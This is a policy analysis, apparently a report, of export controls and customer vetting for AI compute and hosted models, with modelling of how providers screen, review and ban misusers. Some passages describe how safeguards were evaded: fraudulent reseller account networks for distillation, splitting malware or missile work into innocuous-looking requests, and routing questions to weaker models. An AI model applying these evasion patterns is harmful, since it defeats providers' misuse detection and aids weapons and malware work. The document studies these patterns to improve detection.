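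The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to roughly 760 of them. The 400 chips in the Johor order would come to 6.3 million if they were H100s, and the company could rent every one of them to Chinese firms without crossing it. If they were Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 each, the total would be 14.4 million and the rule would apply. (The seller would need a licence for either shipment anyway, because the chips are going to Malaysia.)

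Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are linked and work as a unified whole. This stops an operator from dividing one large cluster into several small ones on paper, but it does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, none of which would know the total. Training one model across all three would be slower and more awkward, but the customer could still train separate models or run finished ones.

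The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Whether a provider needs a licence can therefore depend on both who the Chinese customer is and what it does with the chips. A provider can check the customer's ownership in company records, but it would find it much harder to confirm that 5,000 chips were running a recommender system and not training a language model, since both jobs keep the same kind of chip busy. The inspectors of supercomputer logs had a similar problem telling weather forecasts from missile calculations.

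BIS also left much of its old position in place. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it. The restrictions apply only when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nobody has exported or transferred them, so the 2009 reasoning still seems to apply. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable" claims about the legality of earlier deployments, which suggests that some providers who relied on the old position may have to defend it.

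The new rule also formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. As of December 2026, American export law restricts renting large numbers of chips abroad to Chinese companies, but no longer has a list entry for the models trained on them.

### How Commerce took two models offline

Five months earlier, the government had applied export controls to two models with no such entry in force. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's newest models. That night Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

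Anthropic presumably did this because it could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals. Someone using an account with a Chicago billing address may be Canadian. BIS had told cloud providers in 2009 that they did not have to ask about users' nationality. After the letter, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers to consider whether they now needed ways to determine it.

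The letter worked like the "is informed" letters that BIS sends about particular customers, except that it named a product and covered nearly every foreign user. It took effect immediately, without public comment and without any need to put the models on a control list first. The stated reason was national security. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls, he referred more specifically to "diversion risks", but the passage he published did not explain them. Diversion could happen if customers resold access to their accounts or if someone stole the weights.

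The legal theory is hard to reconcile with BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014. The licence requirement applied to the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, including deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to foreign nationals inside the United States. Customers who send questions to Fable receive neither its weights nor its source code, so under those opinions their use would not involve an export of the model.

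The government could have argued that the answers themselves were exports of technology, which the 2014 opinion left possible, or that Anthropic was providing a service that assisted weapons work. Each argument would justify limits on particular answers or users more easily than a ban on every foreigner. Anthropic complied and the controls lasted less than three weeks, so no court seems to have tested the theory.

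Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter to Anthropic dated June 30, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts as the end of an 18-day standoff. The models came back on July 1. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had worked with the government, and quotes Lutnick as citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. "Now" implies that something had changed since June 12. In his announcement, Lutnick did not explain what had changed or attach public conditions to the models' return. Other developers therefore could not learn from it how to avoid similar controls or get them lifted.

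### Whether this amounts to licensing

Earlier in June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme in which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. According to Lawfare, he cancelled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected, then signed a version with a shorter access period 12 days later. One concern was that voluntary review could become a licensing system.

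Several critics think it has. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published while the models were still offline, calls the programme an involuntary system of preapproval. It cites the action against Fable and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to only a small set of American companies at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only." Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is harsher, calling the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", perhaps motivated by the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

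The administration can answer that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, that OpenAI agreed to a request, and that the letter to Anthropic was a temporary measure about foreign access. These points are accurate, but the letter did mean that Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign nationals for 18 days. Whether developers in general need permission to release a model depends on what happens to a developer that declines to take part, and a company that watched Anthropic lose its best products overnight may not want to risk declining.

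The government finished the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders still did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether developers may share models with foreign governments. An ordinary export licence has an application form, published criteria and a list of controlled items. This system has much of the force of licensing without those protections, so it seems fair to call it "de facto licensing", though the unpublished text could show that companies have more freedom than they appear to.

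The June letter offers little precedent for monitoring how people use AI, because it restricted access by nationality regardless of use. It did not require customers to declare a purpose, and it did not provide for checks on what they did. A Canadian nurse in Toronto lost access on the same terms as a foreign intelligence officer. Americans, including criminals, would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality.

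### What the European Union's text covers

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 defines software exports more broadly. They include sending software or technology out of the EU electronically and "making available in an electronic form" such software or technology to people outside it. A German company that puts controlled software on a server for customers in Brazil may therefore need an authorisation before anyone downloads a copy.

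The definition does not make clear whether the company has made the software available to the Brazilian customers if they can run it but not copy it. One reading is that it has, since they can use all the software's functions. The narrower, American reading is that they have only received a service. National authorities in the EU issue the licences and interpret the text, so a provider could get different answers in different countries.

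A separate article covers technical assistance, including services provided electronically. It requires an authorisation when the assistance relates to a listed item and the provider has been told, or is aware, that the item is for one of the catch-all uses, such as chemical weapons. The American rule on assisting weapons work is similar and also depends on what the provider knows.

The EU rules depend mainly on the recipient's location rather than nationality. They have no general equivalent of the deemed export, so an EU government would have had trouble using them to cut off a Canadian living in Paris.

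### The duties that apply to each kind of supply

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these duties. Under the definitions of "export" and "published" that the Bureau of Industry and Security revised in 2016, the regulations generally do not cover software that anyone may obtain and redistribute freely. A developer can therefore post weights online for anyone to download, including users to whom it could not have sent an unpublished copy. The exemption is less certain if the developer's terms limit who may redistribute the files.

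*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, because serving a large model to many users requires many of them. Congress could also try to restrict publication, but *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

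Chip sales remain the most closely supervised kind of supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of some sales to China that the agency previously presumed it would refuse. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the buyer must also have know-your-customer procedures that keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. A Chinese company that buys American chips may therefore have to screen its users more carefully than an American company that rents out access to the same chips in the United States.

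The table shows the American export rules as of December 2026. Sanctions apply separately and can prohibit providing a service to a user in Iran even where the table shows no licence requirement.

| | What the foreign user gets | When the supplier needs a licence | What the supplier must find out about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | The chip | Depends on the destination, the buyer's headquarters and the end use | Must resolve red flags and check whether the chips will serve Chinese companies remotely |
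| Rented computing, data centre abroad | Use of the chips | If it provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or similar countries | Must check customers' ownership, and their use if it relies on the recommender exception |
| Rented computing, data centre in the United States | Use of the chips | Normally never, unless it knows the service will assist weapons work | No general duty to ask |
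| Hosted model | Answers | Normally never, unless it knows the service will assist weapons work or the government sends a letter like Anthropic's | No general duty to ask |
| Open-weight release | A copy of the model | Normally never, if anyone may obtain the files and pass them on | No duty to ask, and usually no way to find out |

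## Confirming who an AI customer is and what it declares

In a know-your-customer check, a supplier verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. Anthropic and OpenAI now do these checks before they unlock their models' most dangerous abilities, although American export law does not generally require them to. Applicants fill in a form that covers much of what an end-user certificate contains, but most of the two companies' customers never have to complete one.

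### The AI version of a certificate

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the closest match to a certificate. Only organizations can apply. The person submitting the form must show who they are, that they belong to the organization and that they may apply on its behalf. They must also describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organization warrants that its answers are true and agrees to use the service only for the approved work. A false answer is a breach of contract, and OpenAI can cut off access without a refund.

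The organization must also tell OpenAI if any of its answers stop being true. Few arms certificates ask for this.

Most elements of a certificate now have some counterpart in an AI service, but providers ask different customers for different ones.

| Element of a certificate | Counterpart at an AI provider | Who has to supply it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the end user | Photo ID, selfie, business registration number | Applicants for restricted abilities, and some ordinary Claude users |
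| Ownership | Ban on customers controlled from certain countries | Applies to all Claude customers |
| Final destination | Ban on use from unsupported countries | Applies to all Claude customers |
| Declared end use | Description of the planned work | Applicants for restricted abilities |
| Promise not to re-export | Ban on serving outside clients without approval | Applicants to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme |
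| Consent to inspection | Storage of requests and answers, duty to answer further questions | Applicants for restricted abilities, with some exemptions from storage |

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced identity checks for ordinary Claude users who want to use what TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* calls "certain capabilities."

An importing government's signature has no real counterpart in checks on AI customers. The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for its most sensitive cybersecurity access, but that is more like the exporting state deciding whether to grant a licence.

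### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but if its safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, they often pass it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted organizations in those two fields, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic can restore the stricter safeguards for a customer it has approved, whereas Ukraine could not take back 68 tons of weapons.

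For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing programs that exploit flaws | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
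| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a firm that tests other companies' security has to prove that it does this work. Either a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw or a recognized accreditation is enough. A smaller firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and can show a recent contract, test report or client reference.

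Anthropic prefers evidence that it can look up independently, for example in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to security in general. Individuals have to pass a government ID check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, since September 1, 2026 they have also had to log in with a physical security key, which makes an approved account harder to steal or share widely. OpenAI admits in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

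OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have started with different ideas of how many users to admit. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 organizations had access to Mythos in June. Anthropic has since opened applications more widely.

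Anthropic has a separate programme for biology that it developed with the US government. OpenAI takes separate applications for GPT-Rosalind, its service for the most advanced life-sciences research.

### Customers with Chinese owners

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese companies used to sign up through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organization controlled by companies from unsupported countries, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that this includes organizations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. The ban also covers owners from Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

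BIS's suspended ownership rule restricts only companies owned by parties on its lists, whereas Anthropic's rule excludes the subsidiary of any Chinese company, whatever its business.

Indirect ownership can be hard to count. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software house in Jakarta. Multiplying the stakes gives 36 percent, yet the Beijing company controls both firms. Anthropic's wording about control would probably exclude the software house, but Anthropic could apply it only if it knew who controlled the firm. The documents it tells cybersecurity applicants to prepare include a registration number but no ownership records. Staff could use the number to look up the owners in a country with a public register, but elsewhere they would have to ask the applicant.

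Location is easier to fake than ownership. OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, but RTÉ reports that some people there reach American chatbots through virtual private networks, which make a connection seem to come from another country. Blocking Chinese network addresses therefore stops only users who don't hide theirs.

### How false declarations get through

Dishonest AI customers have much the same options as arms traffickers.

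- The account holder may not exist, or may be using someone else's identity. Checking documents works best against this.
- A real customer may resell its access to people the provider has refused. It has passed an honest identity check, so the provider has to rely on its promise not to resell.
- A legitimate company may stand between the provider and the user. Many businesses buy access to several models and offer them through one service, and the provider may see only the business.
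- A real customer may lie about its purpose. A security firm with certified staff can test a network whose owner never hired it.

A security firm that Anthropic has approved to use Claude with looser safeguards for its own work needs separate approval to use it that way for clients. The firm can then give clients finished reports that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let a firm's customers question the model directly with the looser safeguards.

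A false purpose is the hardest to catch because every document is in order. Anthropic requires companies that test their own systems to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. A reviewer could call that person, just as a call to the hospital in Soweto could have exposed the false purpose given for the order of 200 spark gaps. The call would not help if the person were part of the deception.

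### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

The best evidence of how identity checks fail comes from a dispute about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from doing it to build a competitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these minimum figures:

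| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

That averages about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately, so an employee looking at one account might have seen nothing odd.

Anthropic says the companies gained access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once, mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. Fraudsters most often set up false accounts through Anthropic's offers for education, security research and start-ups, and Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three.

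Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot check its attributions without its records. Anthropic says technical data from some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which would be strong evidence if true. Other companies have made similar complaints. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that Google had documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models.

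On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, the same three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the alleged methods included false accounts, intermediaries that remove identifying data from requests, and a grey market in resold access. The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it.

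If the agencies are right, the ownership ban did not keep these companies out. The agencies say Z.AI was extracting answers from Claude by mid-2026, well after Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned customers everywhere. The ban may still have made access more expensive, since a company that has to go through resellers presumably pays them.

A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also said in July that many American companies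 had distilled Chinese models.

The Chinese officials are right about the technique, since distillation isn't illegal in itself. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American agencies acknowledge its legitimate uses. But this doesn't answer the accusation about the accounts. A company that signs up under a false name has made a false declaration, whatever it does with the answers. Like Charles Taylor's arms brokers, it had to lie to get what it wanted, because Anthropic would have refused an honest request.

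Sources also disagree about how much the copying helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

### One shipment or any number of questions

An end-user certificate covers a known quantity of known goods, so an official can ask whether the buyer needs that much. An AI account takes minutes to open, and its holder can ask for help with a tax return and with malware on the same day. A declaration of intended use broad enough to cover everything an honest customer might ask would therefore rule out very little.

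The scale also differs. Anthropic counted about eight times as many false accounts in just three campaigns as the number of DSP-83 certificates the State Department expects in a year.

Declarations become useful again in restricted programmes because these cover fewer uses. Nobody can list all the legitimate uses of Claude, but a reviewer can judge whether a company has a good reason to write programs that break into computers. There are also few enough applicants for people to read their documents.

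### Choosing 2,000 customers to check

Suppose a provider has a million customers and can review the documents of 2,000 a year. If each review takes half a day, this is full-time work for about five people, and reviewing every customer would take about 2,300 people. Suppose also that a reseller controls 20,000 of the accounts under false names, and that a review exposes a false account half the time.

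If the provider picks the 2,000 customers it reviews at random, it will review about 40 of the reseller's accounts and expose about 20. The reseller will still have about 19,980 accounts and can replace the exposed ones the same day. If 900 customers have applied for restricted abilities, the provider will review only about two of them.

It would do better to divide the reviews like this:

| Group | Customers | Reviews |
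|---|---|---|
| Applicants for restricted cybersecurity or biology abilities | 900 | 900 |
| Companies that pass access on to others | 300 | 300 |
| Other customers with the heaviest use | 4,000 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 994,800 | 300 |

The applicants come first because they could do the most harm, and because a rejected one can't easily come back under another name. To pose as a different small testing firm, it would need a company at least a year old and two more certified testers. By contrast, someone whose ordinary account is closed loses almost nothing. Resellers are worth reviewing because a single one may provide access to thousands of users.

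The provider can review only one in eight of the heaviest users, so it should start with those whose owners are hard to identify or whose use does not fit their business. It should choose the last 300 customers it reviews at random. These reviews would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one of the reseller's accounts. The provider would then know it had a problem, but to solve it, it would need to find what the false accounts have in common.

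This plan would miss anyone who needs relatively few answers. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper by researchers in Shanghai who selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples from them. AsiaOne does not accuse them of using false accounts, but someone could collect that many answers through a single account and still use it far less than the heaviest users do.

The plan also depends on there being only 900 applicants. With 5,000, the provider would have to check most of them automatically and have staff review only the applications for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access suggests it gives those applications a much lighter review than the others.

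### The burden on small and foreign researchers

Large organizations already have most of the documents these programmes ask for. An independent researcher may not have them, and can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access, which does not cover writing exploits. A two-person testing firm founded six months ago is too new to qualify for Red Team Access through its documents alone, although a recent credit for finding a flaw would make up for its age. This exception seems sensible because finding flaws is better evidence of skill than a firm's age.

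The identity checks can also exclude people. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out student cards, digital IDs, photocopies and temporary paper documents, so an honest applicant waiting for a new passport may not be able to use Claude until it arrives. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID and the selfie. Some users worry about what will happen to those records, and a security researcher living under a hostile government has more reason to worry than most.

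In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. A small laboratory without an agreement still faces that friction but is not eligible for the program.

Foreign researchers can meet every condition and still be refused. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only US organizations could use it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company was working with the US government to admit international partners, a process that a hospital laboratory in Nairobi, for example, could do nothing to speed up.

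*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that universities and other research institutions should take on part of this work by vouching for the researchers who use AI tools for biology, and that this could start immediately, without new laws. This would help a doctoral student at a little-known university, whose department knows her far better than OpenAI does, but not someone with no institution. Providers would also have to decide which institutions to believe.

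A refusal has limited consequences for applicants, at least in security work. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, and they can keep using its ordinary models. Since September, those models have included a version of Fable that will look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. A refusal affects biologists more, because Fable's safeguards send questions about life-sciences research to less capable models.

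It is hard to spare small applicants the burden of these checks, because fraudsters most often exploited the low-cost offers for students, researchers and start-ups. Providers could at least publish how many applicants they reject, by country and by size. If they turned away small foreign firms far more often than large American ones, outsiders could ask whether risk or just paperwork explained the difference.

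## Checking AI use after access is granted

The provider of a hosted AI model can look at everything a customer does with it, which no export control officer can do with an exported product. The provider doesn't need to travel, ask a foreign ministry for permission or warn the customer, and it can cut off access at once. BIS selected about one export in 14,600 for a visit in China and Hong Kong, while an AI provider can screen every request. It still can't be certain who is misusing the model, because many of a weapons programme's requests look like those of other customers.

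### From a blocked request to a report

In May 2026 someone asked Claude for help with a grant application. The research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes weeks of fever and severe pain, to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company handled the request, in steps that together replace a visit:

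1. Automated screening. A classifier, a program trained to recognize dangerous content, blocked the request.
2. Human review. Anthropic's staff read the application and saw that the work would take place at a military research institute, although the researchers seemed to be civilians.
3. Grouping of related accounts. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic does not sell. The platform's developers also held accounts under false names.
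4. Suspension. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform.
5. Report. It told government authorities and the other AI companies whose models the platform used.

All of this happened within the month, whereas BIS's post-shipment verifications of firearms stayed open for an average of 91 days. But the platform's operator returned within days and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The developers also configured the platform to send biology questions to other companies' models, which were more likely to answer.

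Screening can limit harm even when it doesn't end a project. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because classifiers blocked the most dangerous questions on Anthropic's better models, the researcher used two of the weakest, which Anthropic thinks mostly provided clerical help. Selling India a smaller Cray supercomputer had a similar effect.

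### What the ban counts leave out

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. *System Trust and Reporting* (Anthropic, 2026) has the latest figures, and two earlier editions, including Anthropic (2025), have the previous ones.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | – |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | – | – |
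| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but misuse may not have risen as much. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists signing up from an unsupported country as one reason for a ban, alongside breaking the rules on use. A banned student in Shanghai who was doing homework therefore counts the same as a banned missile engineer. In 2025, the description of the figures mentioned only violations of the usage policy. The 2026 version adds the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so some of the increase may come from a change in what Anthropic counts.

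One person or group can also use many accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to copy its model. A provider that closed them all could report more than 15,000 bans or one case.

The appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans users by mistake. It reversed about one in ten of the bans that people appealed, or 0.4 percent of all bans. The share of all bans that were mistaken could be much higher than 0.4 percent, since an honest user may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. But mistakes could be less common among unappealed bans than the one in ten found among appealed ones, since a fraudster with 1,000 accounts has little reason to defend each one.

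Threat reports describe misuse in more detail but cover few cases. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because it had enough information to analyze the attackers' techniques. In total, it banned at least 1,700 times that many accounts in that period. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Anthropic calls the cases in its September 2026 report the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones.

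These figures can't be used to estimate how common misuse is, because they leave out misuse the provider missed and the number of accounts it examined. They do show that providers find forbidden uses that no government had announced, including six weapons-related projects in Anthropic's latest report.

### Ninety real cases among a thousand false ones

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 customers, and 100 of them misuse the service. Its screening flags 90 percent of the misusers and 0.1 percent of the honest customers. Such screening is probably far more accurate than any end-use check described so far.

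The screening flags 90 misusers and misses ten others. It also flags about 1,000 honest customers, so if the provider banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about 11 honest customers for each misuser.

Human review makes bans more accurate but misses more misusers. Suppose reviewers read each flagged account's history, recognize 90 percent of the real misusers, and wrongly condemn 2 percent of the honest customers. The provider would ban 81 misusers and 20 honest customers. About four in five bans would be correct, but the provider would have missed 19 of the 100 misusers instead of ten.

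The false-alarm rate also has to be measured per account, not per request. Suppose a provider has a million honest customers who each send 100 requests a month. If screening wrongly flags one request in 1,000, about 95,000 of those customers will trigger at least one alarm every month. No company could read that many account histories, so a provider has to combine many weak signals before it sends an account to a reviewer.

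Focusing checks on a riskier group helps, but less than one might expect. Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries and found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

### How a forbidden project looks from inside one request

Anthropic's September report describes a familiar kind of export-control case, in which a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy dual-use goods, probably for Russian government and defence customers. He wanted German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and planned to get them through a distributor in China. He said they were for civilian biomedical work.

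One user asked Claude for price requests in three languages, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Many honest purchasing clerks ask for the same things, and Anthropic calls each request "individually mundane." A reviewer who saw only an email to a distributor would have had no reason to object. The requests gave him away when combined with his briefings to his director, which Claude also helped write. In them, he acknowledged that European controls blocked direct sales and proposed routing the goods through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction."

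Some users deliberately split up their work so that no single session reveals its purpose. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles spread its work over many sessions, and had one copy of Claude write code, another do research and a third review the code. Claude blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed.

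Similarly, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer but did worse when he divided the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks. OpenAI had described the same problem a year earlier. Its models refused to write malware for Russian-speaking criminals, so the criminals asked for harmless components and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges, and that it can't independently verify what users do off its platform.

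Grouping sessions and accounts reconnects some of the pieces, but it can also link unrelated people. Twenty students may share a university's network address with one hacker. A provider also cannot group requests it never receives. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Each company would then hold part of the evidence, much as the exporting state and Liberia's air authorities each saw only their own set of the smugglers' papers.

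### What a declared purpose adds

A reviewer can compare the log with the user's declared purpose. If a company says it designs water pumps, the reviewer would expect questions about metal fatigue but not about steering a flying vehicle towards a target. Without the declaration, the steering questions might come from an aerospace student. The amount of use can also be informative, as it was for chemicals in Iraq. A three-person pump company that sends two million requests a month is either reselling its access or doing something it did not declare.

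Declarations also help reduce false alarms by letting the provider concentrate on a smaller group. Suppose 1,200 customers have declared a purpose in order to get restricted abilities or pass access on to others, and 12 of them are misusing the service. The same screening as before would flag about 11 misusers and one honest customer. That is probably too optimistic, because security firms that test networks ask many of the same questions as intruders, which would raise the false-alarm rate in this group. At a rate of 5 percent, about 70 customers would be flagged, including the 11 misusers. That is about one misuser in every six flagged customers, which is still better than one in 12.

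A customer's declared use is a good baseline only if it is specific. "Software development" would cover nearly everything the Yemeni group asked for. Honest customers also change projects, so the provider should ask about a mismatch before banning anyone.

The person making the declaration may also not know the real purpose of the work. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. More recently, Russian operatives set up a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to help run it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the centre's local employees worked in good faith. If one of them had applied for an AI account, they could have described their work truthfully and still misled the provider.

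### A scheme built from the precedents

The experience of export control suggests a yearly programme for a provider with 1,000,000 accounts.

Checks would start with the 1,200 customers who can use restricted model abilities or pass access on to others. Each would declare who will use the model, for what, and roughly how much. The group is small enough for staff to compare every declaration with the customer's log at least once a year, as the Defense Department tries to count every Stinger missile.

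Staff would also review the accounts that screening flags, about 1,090 in the example above. They would record why they chose each account and what they found, which BIS's specialists often failed to do.

They would then review a random sample of the accounts in neither group. Like random export checks, these reviews would seldom catch anyone, but they would show how much misuse the screening misses. The table gives the highest number of misusers that would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with the reviews finding no misuse.

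| Random reviews | If reviewers recognize all misuse | If they recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 accounts (1%) | 20,000 accounts (2%) |
| 3,000 | 1,000 accounts (0.1%) | 2,000 accounts (0.2%) |
| 30,000 | 100 accounts (0.01%) | 200 accounts (0.02%) |

A sample of three thousand seems a reasonable compromise. It would reveal a screening failure that left thousands of misusers undetected, but not the ten that good screening misses. If reviewers found one case, it would represent about 330 others, with a wide margin of error. If each review took half a day, all the reviews together would take about 12 people a year.

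The strongest objection to random reviews is privacy. A taxpayer writes a tax return for the government to read, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A provider could reduce the intrusion by removing names, having software summarize the conversations in an account, and letting a person read the originals only if the summary raises a specific concern. It would then have to check how much the summaries miss. It could also limit random reviews to business accounts, but then it would learn nothing about other accounts.

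The provider should also measure how often its reviews are wrong. It could have outside testers open 100 accounts and carry out realistic but harmless versions of forbidden projects, some split across sessions, without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers found 90 of these accounts, the true detection rate would probably be between 83 and 95 percent. A second team could recheck 300 of the accounts already reviewed, without knowing what the first team had decided.

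Follow-up needs deadlines, because BIS's specialists often acted late and the chikungunya platform was back within days. A provider could suspend the most dangerous accounts immediately, have a person review each suspension within two days, and search for related accounts within a week. If the provider hadn't reached a decision after 30 days, a senior manager outside the sales department would have to explain why. These deadlines would also help customers suspended by mistake.

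Finally, the provider would publish its results by reason. It should count confirmed weapons work, false identities, unsupported countries and unanswered questions separately, so that readers don't have to guess what a total means, as they do with the Blue Lantern reports. It should also publish how it discovered each kind of case, how many reviews were overdue, and how many bans it reversed. This would not require a new kind of report, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already makes Anthropic complete standard templates about content moderation on parts of Claude, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

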